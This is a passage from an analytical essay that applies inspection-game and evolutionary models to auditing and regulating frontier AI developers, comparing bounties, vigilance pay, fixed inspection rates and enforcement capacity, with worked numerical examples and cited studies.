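A larger bounty would still not keep auditors vigilant. With a bounty of 2, high-quality auditing pays once more than 83% of companies are unsafe. Auditors would then improve, and companies would respond by becoming safe. As in the rare-strategy result, this would leave auditors with no violations to catch and no bounties to earn.

The problem is worse when companies adjust their behavior to their auditor. Suppose all 50 companies behave safely only when their auditor is of high quality, and just one auditor is. Nearly every company is then unsafe, but that auditor finds no violations. In the inspection game, by contrast, any inspector who still inspects profits once the violation rate exceeds k/r.

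*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) found the same feedback in a model with users, AI developers and regulators. The regulators earn a reward only for catching unsafe developers. When all users adopt AI, regulators gain from enforcing the rules if the share of unsafe developers exceeds the cost of regulation divided by the net reward (the reward minus the cost of punishing). In one example, the cost of regulation is 0.5 and the net reward is 1.5, so the threshold is one third. Regulators relaxed enforcement when development was safe and resumed it when development became unsafe, in an endless cycle.

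Paying for vigilance doesn't automatically solve this. In the first row of the table above, where companies are always safe, a low-quality auditor earns 1 more than a high-quality one under either scheme. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that auditors can become complacent in this situation and that unsafe behaviour can then return. The scheme's incentive comes from the last row, where an auditor who stops investing loses the payment because the companies notice and become unsafe.

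Suppose a monitor receives V and has to return it after missing a violation. The success of this scheme depends on whether developers can see how closely the monitor is looking. In the inspection game, they can't. If developers commit violations at rate x, an idle monitor keeps V(1 − x) on average. An active monitor, who catches a violation with probability d and spends k on monitoring, keeps V(1 − x(1 − d)) − k. The difference is xdV − k, so monitoring is worthwhile only when x is above k/(dV). The threshold would be the same if V were a bounty for catching a violation. Under both schemes, monitors would stop looking if the violation rate fell below it.

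Now let a share c of developers comply only under a good monitor, and let a share u violate in any case. Assume that each monitor has one developer and that poor monitors detect nothing. Being a good monitor then pays under these conditions:

| Scheme | Condition |
|---|---|
| Bounty r | udr > k |
| Vigilance pay V | (ud + c)V > k |

Developers who comply only when a good monitor is watching add nothing to the monitor's incentive to work under a bounty, but under vigilance pay they can keep the monitor working even if no one commits a violation. If no developer violates unconditionally, this requires at least 83% of developers to be of this kind when V is 1.2 and k is 1. In a group of eight, that means seven. With V at 2 and the same k, half are enough.

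AI developers may well behave this way, since they negotiate the terms of outside assessments and know what an assessor can examine. For example, a developer that gives an assessor only a few days with a finished model knows which shortcuts the assessor will miss.

The small number of developers is a bigger problem. When Bova and colleagues reduced the number of AI companies from 50 to 10, the companies divided their time more evenly among the three strategies, and fewer auditors chose high quality in the dilemma zone. In a small group, chance more often moves companies to a strategy under which high-quality auditing isn't worthwhile for auditors. Paying for vigilance still reduced risk, but Bova and colleagues warned that auditing might no longer be enough to protect society. Reducing the number of auditors to 10 made no difference. The frontier has about eight developers, so the results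 for 10 companies are more relevant than those for 50.

Alalawi and colleagues tested an arrangement in which regulators received funding only when users adopted AI, and users refused to adopt it if the regulator had a reputation for not enforcing the rules. This funding acts like f in the formula above because it depends on enforcement, not on catching violations. With funding of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, regulators did best to enforce even when every developer was safe. When the cost was 5, it exceeded the funding, and the arrangement failed to secure safe development.

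### Larger rewards in theory and in the laboratory

If a monitor's pay does depend on catches, raising r lowers k/r and should reduce violations. Rauhut tested this with 200 participants, some of whom could steal money from one another while others could pay to inspect them. Stronger rewards for inspectors reduced theft. They also increased inspections, which contradicts the strategic incentive effect and means participants responded to their own incentives more directly than the theory predicts.

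Who receives the fines may also matter to offenders. In *Fines as enforcers' rewards or as a transfer to society at large?*, Baumann, Bienenstock and colleagues (2022) kept the probability of detection fixed, so offenders faced the same expected fine in every version of the experiment. But the fine deterred more when the enforcers received the money than when it went to society at large. Offenders' financial self-interest can't explain the difference, and it's hard to know whether a company's legal department would react the same way.

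Rewards for the inspected side can also change the threshold. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for violators with bonuses for compliers. Standard theory predicts that fines reduce violations and bonuses increase them. The reason is easiest to see if the inspector pays the bonus and keeps the fine. A bonus of 1 for each complier visited raises the threshold in the running example from 25% to (1 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 40%, because visits to compliers now cost more. A fine of 4 paid to the inspector lowers it to 1/8, or 12.5%. In the experiment, fines deterred violations. The research briefing *Bankers, beware* reports that bonuses did not make participants in the role of workers try harder, and that workers and employers together earned 19% more with fines than with bonuses. A regulator that wanted to reward compliant AI developers should therefore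 not take the money from its inspection budget.

The literature on inspection games, which Andreozzi has reviewed, also shows that if the inspector moves first, a stronger incentive to enforce the rule can increase violations. If the inspector in the running example (g = 4, p = 10, k = 1, r = 4) also loses 4 from every unpunished violation, securing compliance yields the inspector about −0.4 per encounter. Inspecting slightly too little and letting everyone violate yields about 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = −1.2, so the inspector prefers compliance. If the reward doubles to 8, letting everyone violate yields about 0.4 × 7 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.4, so the inspector prefers to allow the violations and collect the rewards. If both sides chose at the same time, doubling the reward would instead lower the violation rate from 12.5% to about 8%.

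A sole enforcer with a long time horizon could be in this position. It would only have to learn that a few visible violations each year help its budget, and it would not have to announce anything.

### Whether anyone can verify vigilance

Vigilance pay depends on missed violations coming to light. If they do so only with probability q, a monitor who neglects the work often keeps the money. If every developer complies only under a good monitor, the payment then has to exceed k/q instead of k. When one missed violation in ten becomes known, the payment has to be more than ten times the cost of the inspections.

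For AI developers, q probably varies widely with the kind of violation. Hugging Face noticed that someone was attacking it, but a skipped safety test that leads to no accident may never become public. Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a government able to monitor AI companies independently. They also point out that successful auditing makes incidents rare, which leaves the government with little evidence to tell good auditors from poor ones. The government could judge auditors by the small deviations they find, but only if the methods that detect small deviations also detect dangerous ones.

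*Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) shows that two levels of monitoring can produce the same number of catches, and that the monitor prefers the lower one because it takes less effort. Suppose the share of developers who commit violations falls linearly from 100% when monitors check nobody to zero when they check everybody. If monitors check 20% of developers, 80% commit violations and monitors catch 16% of all developers. If they check 80%, 20% commit violations and they again catch 16%. A funder who sees only the catches can't tell which level of monitoring produced them, and in this example no contract based on catches could get a monitor to check more than half of the developers.

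But when inspectors care strongly about preventing violations, only high levels of monitoring are achievable, according to *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*. That is an argument for nonprofit assessors with a safety mission, provided they don't care more about access than about the mission.

Another option is to penalize negligent auditors more harshly. In Bova and colleagues' model, a large enough penalty for auditors who fail to prevent a disaster eliminated low-quality auditing except where risks were very low. But an auditor with a detection rate of 0.6 misses four in ten unsafe companies even when doing everything right. Bova and colleagues expect that nobody would want the job if careful auditors were often penalized too.

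A funder can check an auditor's work instead of waiting for disasters. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees financial auditors in the United States, with the power to revoke accreditation. Such a body could examine which records an auditor requested and which tests it ran, and the auditor's pay could depend on that. This would make f larger than k and remove the threshold even if developers can't observe the auditor's effort. But auditors could learn to produce the right paperwork without looking hard for violations, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

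A more direct way to measure d would be to plant known faults in a system or its logs and count how many an auditor finds. This would work even if no developer ever violated a rule, but the planted faults would have to be as hard to find as real ones.

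## Whether monitors would stop inspecting for good

Monitors who stop inspecting because it isn't worthwhile might start again once violations become common. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, they can't restart once all of them have stopped, because players only copy strategies still used by someone on their own side. Without this premise, the rare-strategy result would describe a possibly long but temporary lapse in enforcement.

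### When somebody tries the unused strategy

Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, worked out what happens if players nearly always imitate but rarely try something that nobody around them is doing. They call this a mutation, although among people it may just be a mistake.

If mutations are rare enough, each new strategy either disappears or takes over long before the next mutation, so everyone uses the same strategy almost all the time. The population's long-run behaviour therefore depends only on how often each mutation occurs and how likely it is to take over. Suppose that a lone violator takes over a population of compliers with probability 0.3, and a lone complier takes over a population of violators with probability 0.1. If the two mutations are equally frequent, the population spends 75% of its time with everyone violating, whatever the starting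 violation rate x0.

*Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) extends the theory to games between separate populations, such as developers and monitors. While a new strategy spreads or dies out in one population, everyone in the other keeps playing the same strategy, so the payoffs of the new strategy and the one it competes with stay constant. This makes it easy to calculate the probability that the new strategy takes over.

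In the inspection game, these probabilities are all zero or one. Ishikawa and Fontanari show that exactly one kind of newcomer can invade each of the four end states:

| Developers | Monitors | Newcomer who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| All comply | All inspect | An idle monitor |
| All comply | All idle | A violator |
| All violate | All idle | An active monitor |
| All violate | All inspect | A complier |

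Under their copying rule, the newcomer in the last column always earns more than everyone else on its side, so others copy it and it never copies them. Any other newcomer always earns less and ends up copying the others. Each state in the table therefore leads to the next, and the last leads back to the first, so none is final.

The time spent in each state depends only on how long the right newcomer takes to appear. If developers are as likely to experiment with compliance as with violation, and monitors are as likely to resume inspecting as to stop, all developers violate half the time. This figure doesn't depend on x0 or any of the four payoffs, as long as experiments are rare.

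But experiments in the two directions are unlikely to be equally frequent, and Fudenberg and Imhof stress that their relative frequency matters. In one of their examples, with ten players and three strategies, they made users of one strategy about a hundred times less likely to experiment, and the share of time that everybody used that strategy rose from 6% to 87%.

Suppose that monitors in a compliant AI industry take five years on average to begin skipping inspections, and that developers then take two years to try a violation. Once everyone violates, monitors need six months to resume inspecting, and developers need another three months to try complying again. Everyone is therefore violating for 0.75 of every 7.75 years, or about 10% of the time. If monitors take three years to resume instead of six months, the figure rises to 32%. A regulator could reduce this share by making inspections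 harder to stop or easier to restart.

### How long the starting point matters

A long-run average is little comfort if the long run takes decades. Suppose that each of the four changes takes five years on average. If there are very few inspectors, a start below the deterrence threshold k/r leads first to universal violation with idle monitors, and a start above it leads to universal compliance with active ones. Counting from the moment when the industry reaches one of those states, the probability that all developers are violating is:

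| Years later | Start below k/r | Start above k/r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2% |
| 5 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 53% | 47% |
| 20 | 49% | 51% |

The starting rate makes a large difference for five years and hardly any after ten. Ten years is a very long time in AI, so an effect that wears off could still last for the whole period a regulator cares about.

The starting point influences a small group's behavior for longer because someone tries the unused strategy less often. If each monitor tries it once a decade, one of two monitors will try it every five years on average, and one of 100 will try it about every five weeks. Because there are few AI monitors, it is more plausible that inspection, once abandoned, would stay abandoned for years.

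But real monitors restart in response to events rather than at random. California opened its investigation of OpenAI within weeks of the company's disclosure, without first having to see another state benefit from investigating. When a violation causes a visible incident, an idle monitor may resume within weeks. A skipped safety test that harms nobody gives the monitor no such prompt, so the effects of starting below the threshold could last longest for violations of this kind.

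Idle inspectors can prevent universal violation by experimenting with inspection more often. In the earlier case of 1,000 people and 10 inspectors, with 10% violating at the start, inspection disappears early. Violation then takes about 1,650 steps to climb from 25%, where inspecting becomes worthwhile, to 50%. Suppose an idle inspector has a 1 in 200 chance of resuming at each decision, whatever colleagues are doing. Many of these attempts fail because an inspector who visits a complier may give up again, but inspection still has about a 96% chance of becoming re-established before half the population violates. If the chance of resuming is 1 in 1,000 per decision, that figure falls to about 48%.

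So the premise that inspection never returns fails if inspectors exercise even a little independent judgement and reconsider often.

### Fixing the inspection rate by law

A statute can take the decision away from the monitor by fixing the inspection rate. If that rate is above g/p, a developer expects to lose by violating, whether or not inspections make money for whoever carries them out.

With eight developers and the running example's inspection threshold of 40%, the law would have to require at least four inspections in each period, because three would cover only 37.5% of the industry. With four inspections, a violator would gain 4 and face an average penalty of 5. If a violation is worth one week's revenue and the penalty is the maximum European fine, the threshold is 64%, and the law would have to require six inspections. In both cases the monitor must choose the developers at random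 and keep the choice secret, because a developer that knows it won't be inspected that period can violate safely.

Inspection game theorists call this kind of commitment inspector leadership. Von Stengel, who credits the idea to a 1966 paper by Michael Maschler, imagines the inspector using a roulette wheel whose odds the other side can verify. He studied an inspector who must spread a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods, while the inspected side can see and count the visits.

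Suppose that a monitor can afford two inspections of a developer in the next four quarters. The developer has one violation in mind, which earns it 4 if it succeeds and costs it 6 if the monitor catches it, so the ratio of loss to gain, b, is 1.5. von Stengel's formula gives the probability of inspecting in the first quarter as

(b + 3) / (b² + 4b + 6) = 4.5 / 14.25 = 32%

The probability in later quarters depends on how many inspections are left. At these odds the developer gains nothing by violating early. In the leadership game it complies until the monitor has no inspections left, then violates immediately. The chance that the monitor uses both inspections before the last quarter is 3/14.25, or 21%.

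Commitment greatly reduces the monitor's expected loss. Suppose the monitor loses 1 from an undetected violation and 0.5 from a detected one, since even a detected violation means that deterrence has failed. With commitment, its expected loss is 0.21. Without commitment, and with the same probabilities, the developer sometimes violates while inspections remain, and the expected loss is 0.71.

The remaining 21% arises entirely because the developer can see when the inspection budget will run out. If the budget renews every quarter and funds inspections at a rate above g/p, the developer has no last inspection to wait for.

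### An inspector who looks ahead

A monitor that expects to be around for a long time may keep inspecting without a law requiring it to. Andreozzi's 2010 model has a single long-lived inspector facing a population of potential offenders who adapt gradually and don't look ahead. The model treats the inspector's choice as an optimal control problem, in which each decision accounts for its effect on later behaviour. The inspector obtains the same payoff as one who could commit to an inspection rate.

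The replicator equation for violators offers a way to see why. Let the inspector choose the inspection rate y freely at every moment, and let each unpunished violation cost the inspector an amount L. The odds of violation rise whenever y is below g/p and fall whenever it is above. Unless violation is to vanish or take over completely, the inspection rate must therefore average g/p over a long period. The same equation implies that the inspector meets violators, on average, at g/p times the average violation rate X. The inspector's average payoff per encounter is then

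X [ (g/p)r − (1 − g/p)L ] − k(g/p)

In the running example, this is X(1.6 − 0.6L) − 0.4. Timing cannot improve it, because only the average violation rate matters.

If L is 4, the bracket is negative and the inspector wants as few violations as possible. Suppose half the population violates at first. The inspector can inspect every time until violation falls to 5%, then hold inspection at 40%. By the time violation reaches 5%, each person has had about three chances to reconsider. The long-run average payoff is −0.44, close to the −0.4 that commitment to full compliance would yield. The gap shrinks if the inspector drives violation below 5% before easing off. A short-sighted inspector with the same payoffs would stop at 5%, because the next inspection would subtract 1 from its payoff and add only 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 on average.

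If L is below gr/(p − g), or about 2.67 in the example, the bracket is positive and the same foresight harms the public, because the inspector does best by keeping violation close to 100% and collecting the rewards. Von Stengel's condition for leadership to produce compliance gives the same cutoff for these payoffs. A long-lived agency therefore protects compliance only if it cares enough about the violations it misses.

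Andreozzi's set-up fits AI enforcement better than imitation does in one respect, because a sole enforcer such as the European Commission has no colleague to copy. *Evolutionary Inspection and Corruption Games* (2016) makes a similar change. Its inspected population imitates, but its single inspector decides anew each period how much of a renewable budget to spend, so it can spend little in one period and a lot in the next.

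The fit is poorer for developers. There are only a few frontier developers, they have legal departments, and at least some presumably think about how a regulator will react.

### Inspecting in order to learn

Monitors can also have a reason to inspect when they expect to find nothing. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models a monitor that doesn't know whether the current risk is high or low. Opportunities for violations arise only when the risk is high, and the risk changes from time to time. Catching a violation proves that the risk is high, and inspecting without finding one makes a low risk more likely. If the monitor doesn't inspect, it learns nothing about the risk.

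A short-sighted monitor that hasn't committed to a fixed inspection rate cuts back when the expected harm falls below the cost of inspecting, and may then fail to notice that the risk has risen. Che and colleagues found that such a monitor does no better in the long run than one that ignores its data. A monitor that values information keeps inspecting part of the time, even after a long quiet period. Developers who know this violate less, so valuing information can partly substitute for committing to a fixed rate.

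One limit that matters for AI is that even the forward-looking monitor eventually stops inspecting if the violation rate is fixed at a low enough level, because the information isn't worth its cost. This resembles the collapse of inspection below k/r, but it results from careful planning instead of imitation.

The deterrent effect also disappears if developers have the same detection data as the monitor, because they can then tell when the monitor is likely to relax. An AI developer knows what assessors have found in its own systems, and because there are so few developers, those findings may be a large part of all the detection data.

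Reports from victims and whistleblowers partly replace inspection as a source of information. In an extension of the model, these reports allow even a short-sighted monitor to gain from its data, because it can learn that the risk has changed without inspecting.

### Budgets and political will can lapse

But laws and agencies don't guarantee that inspections will continue. A legislature can keep an inspection duty in law and cut the money for it, and an agency's new leaders can have other priorities.

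Monitors could plausibly stop inspecting for good. Georgetown Law's *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (2026) concludes that US federal agencies lack the resources and legal powers to police the information economy adequately, and sometimes lack the will. In a Biden-era proposal, the Federation of American Scientists said that the budgets and staff of the US antitrust agencies had fallen steadily while the volume of permitted mergers rose.

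Cheaper inspection does not necessarily help. In *Man vs. Machine*, a field experiment on automated enforcement of environmental rules, Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023) note that new technology can detect every violation at almost no extra cost, yet few authorities use it. A related brief from the Cato Institute (2023), on smart meters that detect breaches of outdoor watering rules in Fresno, California, adds that authorities that adopt such technology often use it inconsistently. One explanation is that enforcing rules more strictly can hurt authorities politically. In the inspection game that harm counts toward k, so a regulator with nearly free automated monitoring could still have a high deterrence threshold.

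Under the European arrangements, inspections could lapse less visibly. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Commission has indicated that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code of practice, and that they can expect "increased trust". This does not set an inspection rate. If trust means fewer checks on companies with clean records, it could have much the same effect as a monitor losing interest after finding no violations.

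Even a temporary lapse in inspection can do damage. If an inspection programme survives for eight years on average and takes two years to replace, developers face no inspection 20% of the time. With eight developers who reconsider once a month and copy one another as in the model, violation spreads from the first company to all eight in about seven months once inspection has stopped. A two-year gap is easily long enough for that, but a gap of two or three months probably isn't.

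Monitors therefore don't have to commit to inspecting forever, but any interruption should be shorter than the time developers need to notice it and change their behaviour. Multi-year funding would help, and so would keeping a small team in place through quiet periods, since rebuilding a team from nothing takes longer than enlarging one.

### Developers who anticipate inspection

Developers in the imitation model have to see a violation succeed before they try it. A company that looks ahead can work out that idle monitors will not catch it, so it could start violating as soon as inspection lapses. The seven months in the last example may therefore be an overestimate.

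Foresight could also limit how far violation spreads. Suppose that monitors care only about catches and that k/r is 25%. With eight developers, the first violation raises the violation rate to 12.5%, and inspecting still isn't worthwhile. The second raises it to 25%, where monitors are indifferent between inspecting and not. A third would give them a reason to resume inspecting, so a developer that foresees this may hold back. Two developers might then keep violating while six comply, whereas imitation would have led all eight to violate.

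Such companies can also respond after monitors catch them. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) study a firm that can alter a harmful practice after a regulator detects and penalizes it. The altered version is a new violation that the regulator must also detect. Alterations cost the firm money, and the penalty is capped.

The regulator commits to a detection technology at the start, so inspection can't collapse as it does below k/r. Jin and colleagues found three possible equilibria:

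- full compliance, in which the firm never engages in the harmful practice
- harm until recognition, in which it continues until the regulator catches it and then stops
- persistent redesign, in which it changes the practice after each penalty and carries on

A simplified calculation shows how the three can arise. Suppose a harmful practice earns a developer $1 million a month, each penalty is $4 million, and a redesign costs $2 million. The original practice is profitable only if the regulator takes more than four months on average to recognise it. A redesign is profitable only if the new version lasts more than six months, because it must earn back both the cost of the redesign and the next penalty.

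| Average time to recognition | Developer's best choice | Penalties per year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Redesign after every penalty | 1 |
| 7 months | Redesign after every penalty | 1.7 |
| 5 months | Violate once, then stop | One in total |
| 3 months | Comply | None |

If a regulator invests enough to cut the recognition time from 12 months to 7, it handles 70% more cases, but the developer still causes harm all year round. A smaller further cut, from 7 months to 5, ends the harm after the first case. Jin and colleagues find the same pattern in their model: below a certain level of investment, better monitoring can add to the regulator's workload without reducing total harm, and above that level the firm stops redesigning.

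AI can help the firm too. In the simplified example, if AI tools cut the cost of a redesign from $2 million to $500,000, redesigning pays whenever recognition takes more than four and a half months. The regulator that had cut its recognition time to five months would again face repeated cases. Jin and colleagues likewise find that the regulator's threshold rises when firms use AI to make redesign cheaper.

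This investment threshold differs from the deterrence threshold, k/r, although both concern when monitoring works. The deterrence threshold is the violation rate above which a monitor wants to inspect, while the investment threshold is the amount of monitoring capacity that determines whether a firm wants to keep redesigning. An industry's violation rate could be far above k/r, so that monitors want to inspect and constantly catch violators, while the regulator's capacity is still too low to stop the harm. The investment threshold is more like g/p because it depends on what the firm gains and loses.

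Human reviewers can become the bottleneck. Suppose a regulator's staff can examine 50 automated alerts a month and one alert in five is genuine, so they confirm 10 violations. If the system produces twice as many alerts of the same quality, they still confirm 10, because they can't read the rest. If two alerts in five are genuine, they confirm 20. Jin and colleagues conclude that when review capacity is the limit, the accuracy of the alerts, especially the rate of false alarms, matters as much as the intensity of detection.

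*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a law article on the same problem, distinguishes detecting a practice from recognising it as a violation. A regulator may have the relevant logs and still not realise that a redesigned practice does the same harm as the old one. This seems likely to be a serious problem in monitoring AI developers, because a new model can differ from its predecessor in many ways that have nothing to do with evading a rule.

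Simulations in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) suggest that regulators can reduce the harm caused by firms gaming the rules. The simulated firms learn by trial and error and by imitating competitors. When the regulator only kept adjusting its rules in response, an index of consumer harm fell from 0.202 to 0.194. Rules designed to resist gaming reduced it by 0.025, about three times as much. Such a regulator can, for example, tie penalties to outcomes and randomly change what triggers enforcement. The results depend on assumptions about how firms learn, so the comparison is more useful than the exact figures.

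### How people behave in the laboratory

People in these models either copy whoever did better or calculate the best reply. The theft experiments by Rauhut and by Rauhut and Junker can be used to check both assumptions.

In the Nash equilibrium, a change in the penalty for theft should affect only how often inspectors inspect, and a change in the inspectors' reward should affect only how often people steal. In the laboratory, heavier penalties and larger rewards both reduced theft, but heavier penalties also reduced inspections, while larger rewards increased them.

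Rauhut and Junker attribute the effect of penalties to the limits of people's strategic reasoning. A simple model of such limits lets players choose the better option more often, without choosing it every time. Suppose that the probabilities of violating and inspecting are

x = 1 / (1 + e^−(g − yp)) and y = 1 / (1 + e^−(xr − k))

Each player then leans towards whatever pays better, and leans further the larger the difference. Solving the two equations for the running example gives these rates:

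| Payoffs | Violation: Nash | Violation: noisy choice | Inspection: Nash | Inspection: noisy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 25% | 26% | 40% | 51% |
| Penalty doubled to 20 | 25% | 7% | 20% | 33% |
| Reward doubled to 8 | 12.5% | 16% | 40% | 57% |

The noisy model's predictions change in the same direction as the participants' behavior in all four comparisons. The model isn't fitted to their data, so this doesn't prove that people choose this way. But it shows that a modest amount of noise is enough to restore much of the deterrent effect of penalties, even without finite populations or fixation.

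Noisy choosers also never abandon a strategy entirely. With these payoffs, 27% of inspectors would inspect even if nobody violated, so an industry of such monitors would always have some who inspect and whom others could copy. But if all the payoffs were ten times as large and people's sensitivity to them stayed the same, fewer than one inspector in 20,000 would inspect a fully compliant population.

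The experiments are weaker evidence on whether inspection would return after a long absence. Laboratory inspectors who stop inspecting keep the post, the money and the power to start again, whereas an agency that has stopped inspecting AI developers may have lost the staff who knew how to do it. The experiments also don't settle whether penalties have the U-shaped effect that Ishikawa and Fontanari found, because comparing a lighter penalty with a heavier one can't show whether penalties in between are more dangerous than both.

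## Models in which rare violations stay rare

In the rare-strategy result, a few violators can take over because monitors see little point in looking for them. The outcome also depends on the starting violation rate in other models, but in the opposite direction. Monitors in these models are willing to act, so a few violators fail, but a large number succeed because the monitors have too much to do.

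### Enforcement swamping

Kleiman's *When Brute Force Fails* (2005), a report for the US Department of Justice, calls this problem enforcement swamping. If the resources for catching and punishing offenders stay roughly constant, each additional offence lowers the risk of punishment for all other offenders, which makes offending more attractive.

His example has 1,000 commuters who can pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 ticket in a car park meant for shoppers. One attendant can write 100 tickets a day. If all 1,000 park illegally, each has a 10% chance of a ticket and expects to lose $3, so nobody has a reason to pay for parking. If everyone else parks legally, a lone offender is certain to get a ticket. Both situations are Nash equilibria. The tipping point is 300 illegal parkers, where the average fine is $10. Parking legally costs less than risking a ticket only when fewer than 300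 people park illegally.

Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, found that multiple equilibria arise naturally when an authority must choose its resources in advance and can't expand them later. Large cities have a similar problem with traffic fines. According to *Rule Enforcing Through Ordering* (2023), officials can take only a small number of minor offenders to court, and a large fraction of offenders ignore the fine.

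Kleiman developed the theory with Beau Kilmer in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* and summarised it in a 2009 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*. They showed that more enforcement capacity can reduce both violations and the total amount of punishment, because a convincing threat rarely has to be carried out. A temporary increase can also have a lasting effect. In the car park, four attendants would raise the average fine to $12, enough to make illegal parking a losing choice. Once the commuters had switched to parking legally, three of the four attendants could leave.

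### Ten developers and two investigations

Suppose that there are ten AI developers and that an enforcer can complete two full investigations a year. As in the running example, a violation gains the developer 4 and the penalty is 10. The enforcer learns at no cost who is in breach, perhaps from incident reports, but can't penalize anyone without a full investigation. If it chooses among the violators at random, they face these odds:

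| Violators | Risk of a penalty for each | Average penalty | Net gain from violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100% | 10 | −6 |
| 3 | 67% | 6.7 | −2.7 |
| 4 | 50% | 5 | −1 |
| 5 | 40% | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 33% | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 25% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 20% | 2 | 2 |

The tipping point is five violators. In general it is Cp/g, where C is the number of investigations the enforcer can complete. The penalty matters here, unlike in the rare-strategy result. Doubling it to 20 would move the tipping point to ten, so violators would break even only if all ten developers violated.

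The enforcer imposes two penalties a year whether two developers violate or ten, so the number of penalties is a poor measure of the number of violations. With five investigations a year, a developer would lose money by violating even if all the others did too. Once every developer complied, the enforcer could go back to two investigations.

Kleiman's other remedy needs no extra capacity. The enforcer announces the order in which it will investigate violators, such as starting with the developer that has the largest training run. The first two developers on the list then comply because they are sure to be penalized if they violate. The third and fourth are now sure to be penalized for a violation, so they comply too, and so on down the list. This works only if developers believe the announcement and expect those above them to reason in the same way. It could also be politically awkward, since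 OpenAI has already complained that California singled it out.

A more serious difficulty is that the enforcer has to know whom to investigate. A parking attendant can see which cars are parked illegally. If the AI enforcer had to pick two of the ten developers at random, each violator would face a 20% risk of investigation no matter how many others were violating. There would be no tipping point, and a developer would always do better by violating.

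Imperfect leads give results in between. If each compliant developer has a one-in-five chance of looking as suspicious as a violator, the tipping point falls from five violators to just under four. If the chance is one in two, even a lone violator's risk is slightly below 40%, so universal compliance is no longer stable.

### When compliers pay for enforcement

Meacci and colleagues study enforcement funded by the taxes of people who comply. Evasion shrinks the budget, which makes evaders harder to catch. In their model, this feedback is not enough to create a tipping point.

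Let c be the share of people who pay their taxes and D the yearly rate at which the authority would catch an evader if everyone else paid. Because the budget is proportional to c, the actual rate is Dc. An evader who gets caught goes back to paying and also loses F years' worth of tax as a sanction. Payers copy evaders at a rate proportional to λ and to the profit from evading, and evaders give up of their own accord at rate μ. Leaving out education and people who start evading without copying anyone, the growth rate of evasion is

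λc(1 − FDc) − Dc − μ

The bracket is the yearly profit from evading, measured in years of tax: the tax saved minus the average sanction.

Without sanctions, F is zero and the growth rate becomes (λ − D)c − μ. Evaders recruit from among the payers, who also fund the police, so recruitment and detection weaken in the same proportion when compliance falls. The society therefore has only one stable state for any given budget. Policing alone can make that state better or worse but can't create a tipping point.

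Sanctions add the term −λFDc², which weakens faster than recruitment does. If compliance falls by half, recruitment falls by half, but the deterrent effect of sanctions on potential imitators falls by three quarters. Evasion that would die out when rare can then sustain itself when common. Meacci and colleagues found that two stable states exist for some budgets if

F > μ / [λ(λ − 2μ)]

provided that λ is more than twice μ. With their values of 0.1 for λ and 0.01 for μ, the sanction must exceed 1.25 years of tax. Education can have the same effect if it makes evasion feel more shameful, because taxes pay for it too.

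Where there are two stable states, restoring compliance takes a larger budget than maintaining it. These are the budgets as a share of common wealth:

| Sanction, in years of tax | Budget to maintain compliance | Budget to restore it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7% | 5.7% | 1.2 |
| 30 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.8% | 1.8% | 2.1 |

With a sanction of 30 and a budget of 3%, for instance, evasion by a small group dies out, but a society in which most people already evade stays that way. Heavier sanctions lower both budgets but widen the gap between them. Recovery is also slow. In a version with some spontaneous evasion, it takes 80 to 90 years even with a budget 50% above the level needed to restore compliance. The rates come from an older model rather than from taxpayer data, so I would put more weight on the existence of the gap than on the number of years.

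Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a similar trap with fines. An authority can lower the fine for some time with little increase in crime, but once the fine falls below a critical value, the norm of honesty collapses. Raising the fine back to its old level is then not enough to restore the norm.

Meacci and colleagues recommend a fixed budget because it removes the tipping point in their tax model, whereas in Kleiman's car park a fixed capacity creates one. The results differ because Meacci and colleagues assume that the budget sets the chance of catching each evader, so if ten times as many people evade, ten times as many are caught. Kleiman's attendant can write only 100 tickets, however many drivers break the rules. An automated scan of every developer's logs is closer to the tax model, and an investigation by a team of lawyers is closer to the car park.

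### Too little interest or too much work

| | Monitors lose interest | Monitors have too many cases |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement fails when violations are | Rare | Common |
| Dividing line | Violation rate of k/r | Cp/g violators |
| Start below the line | Violation takes over | Violation dies out |
| Start above the line | Violation dies out | Violation takes over |
| Effect of a heavier penalty | None when monitors are very few | Moves the line up |
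| Remedy | Pay that doesn't depend on catches | More capacity, or an announced order |

An industry can have both problems. The good equilibrium in the car park requires an attendant who keeps patrolling even when everyone parks legally, but an attendant paid by commission on tickets might leave because he would have none to write.

To combine the two, suppose an enforcer oversees ten developers and can complete up to three investigations a year. Watching for signs of a violation costs the enforcer 1 per developer, or 10 in total, and each penalty is worth 4 to it. Watching is therefore worthwhile only if at least three developers violate the rules. The tipping point for three investigations is 7.5.

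| Violators | What the enforcer does | What happens to violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Doesn't watch | Rises |
| 3 to 7 | Watches and can cope | Falls |
| 8 to 10 | Watches but can't cope | Rises |

If the enforcer reacts quickly, the number of violators stays at around two or three developers. If it reacts slowly, there may be eight violators before it resumes investigating, and the three investigations that would have deterred seven no longer deter anyone. A temporary lapse in monitoring can therefore raise the number of violators permanently.

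### Mines and reactors

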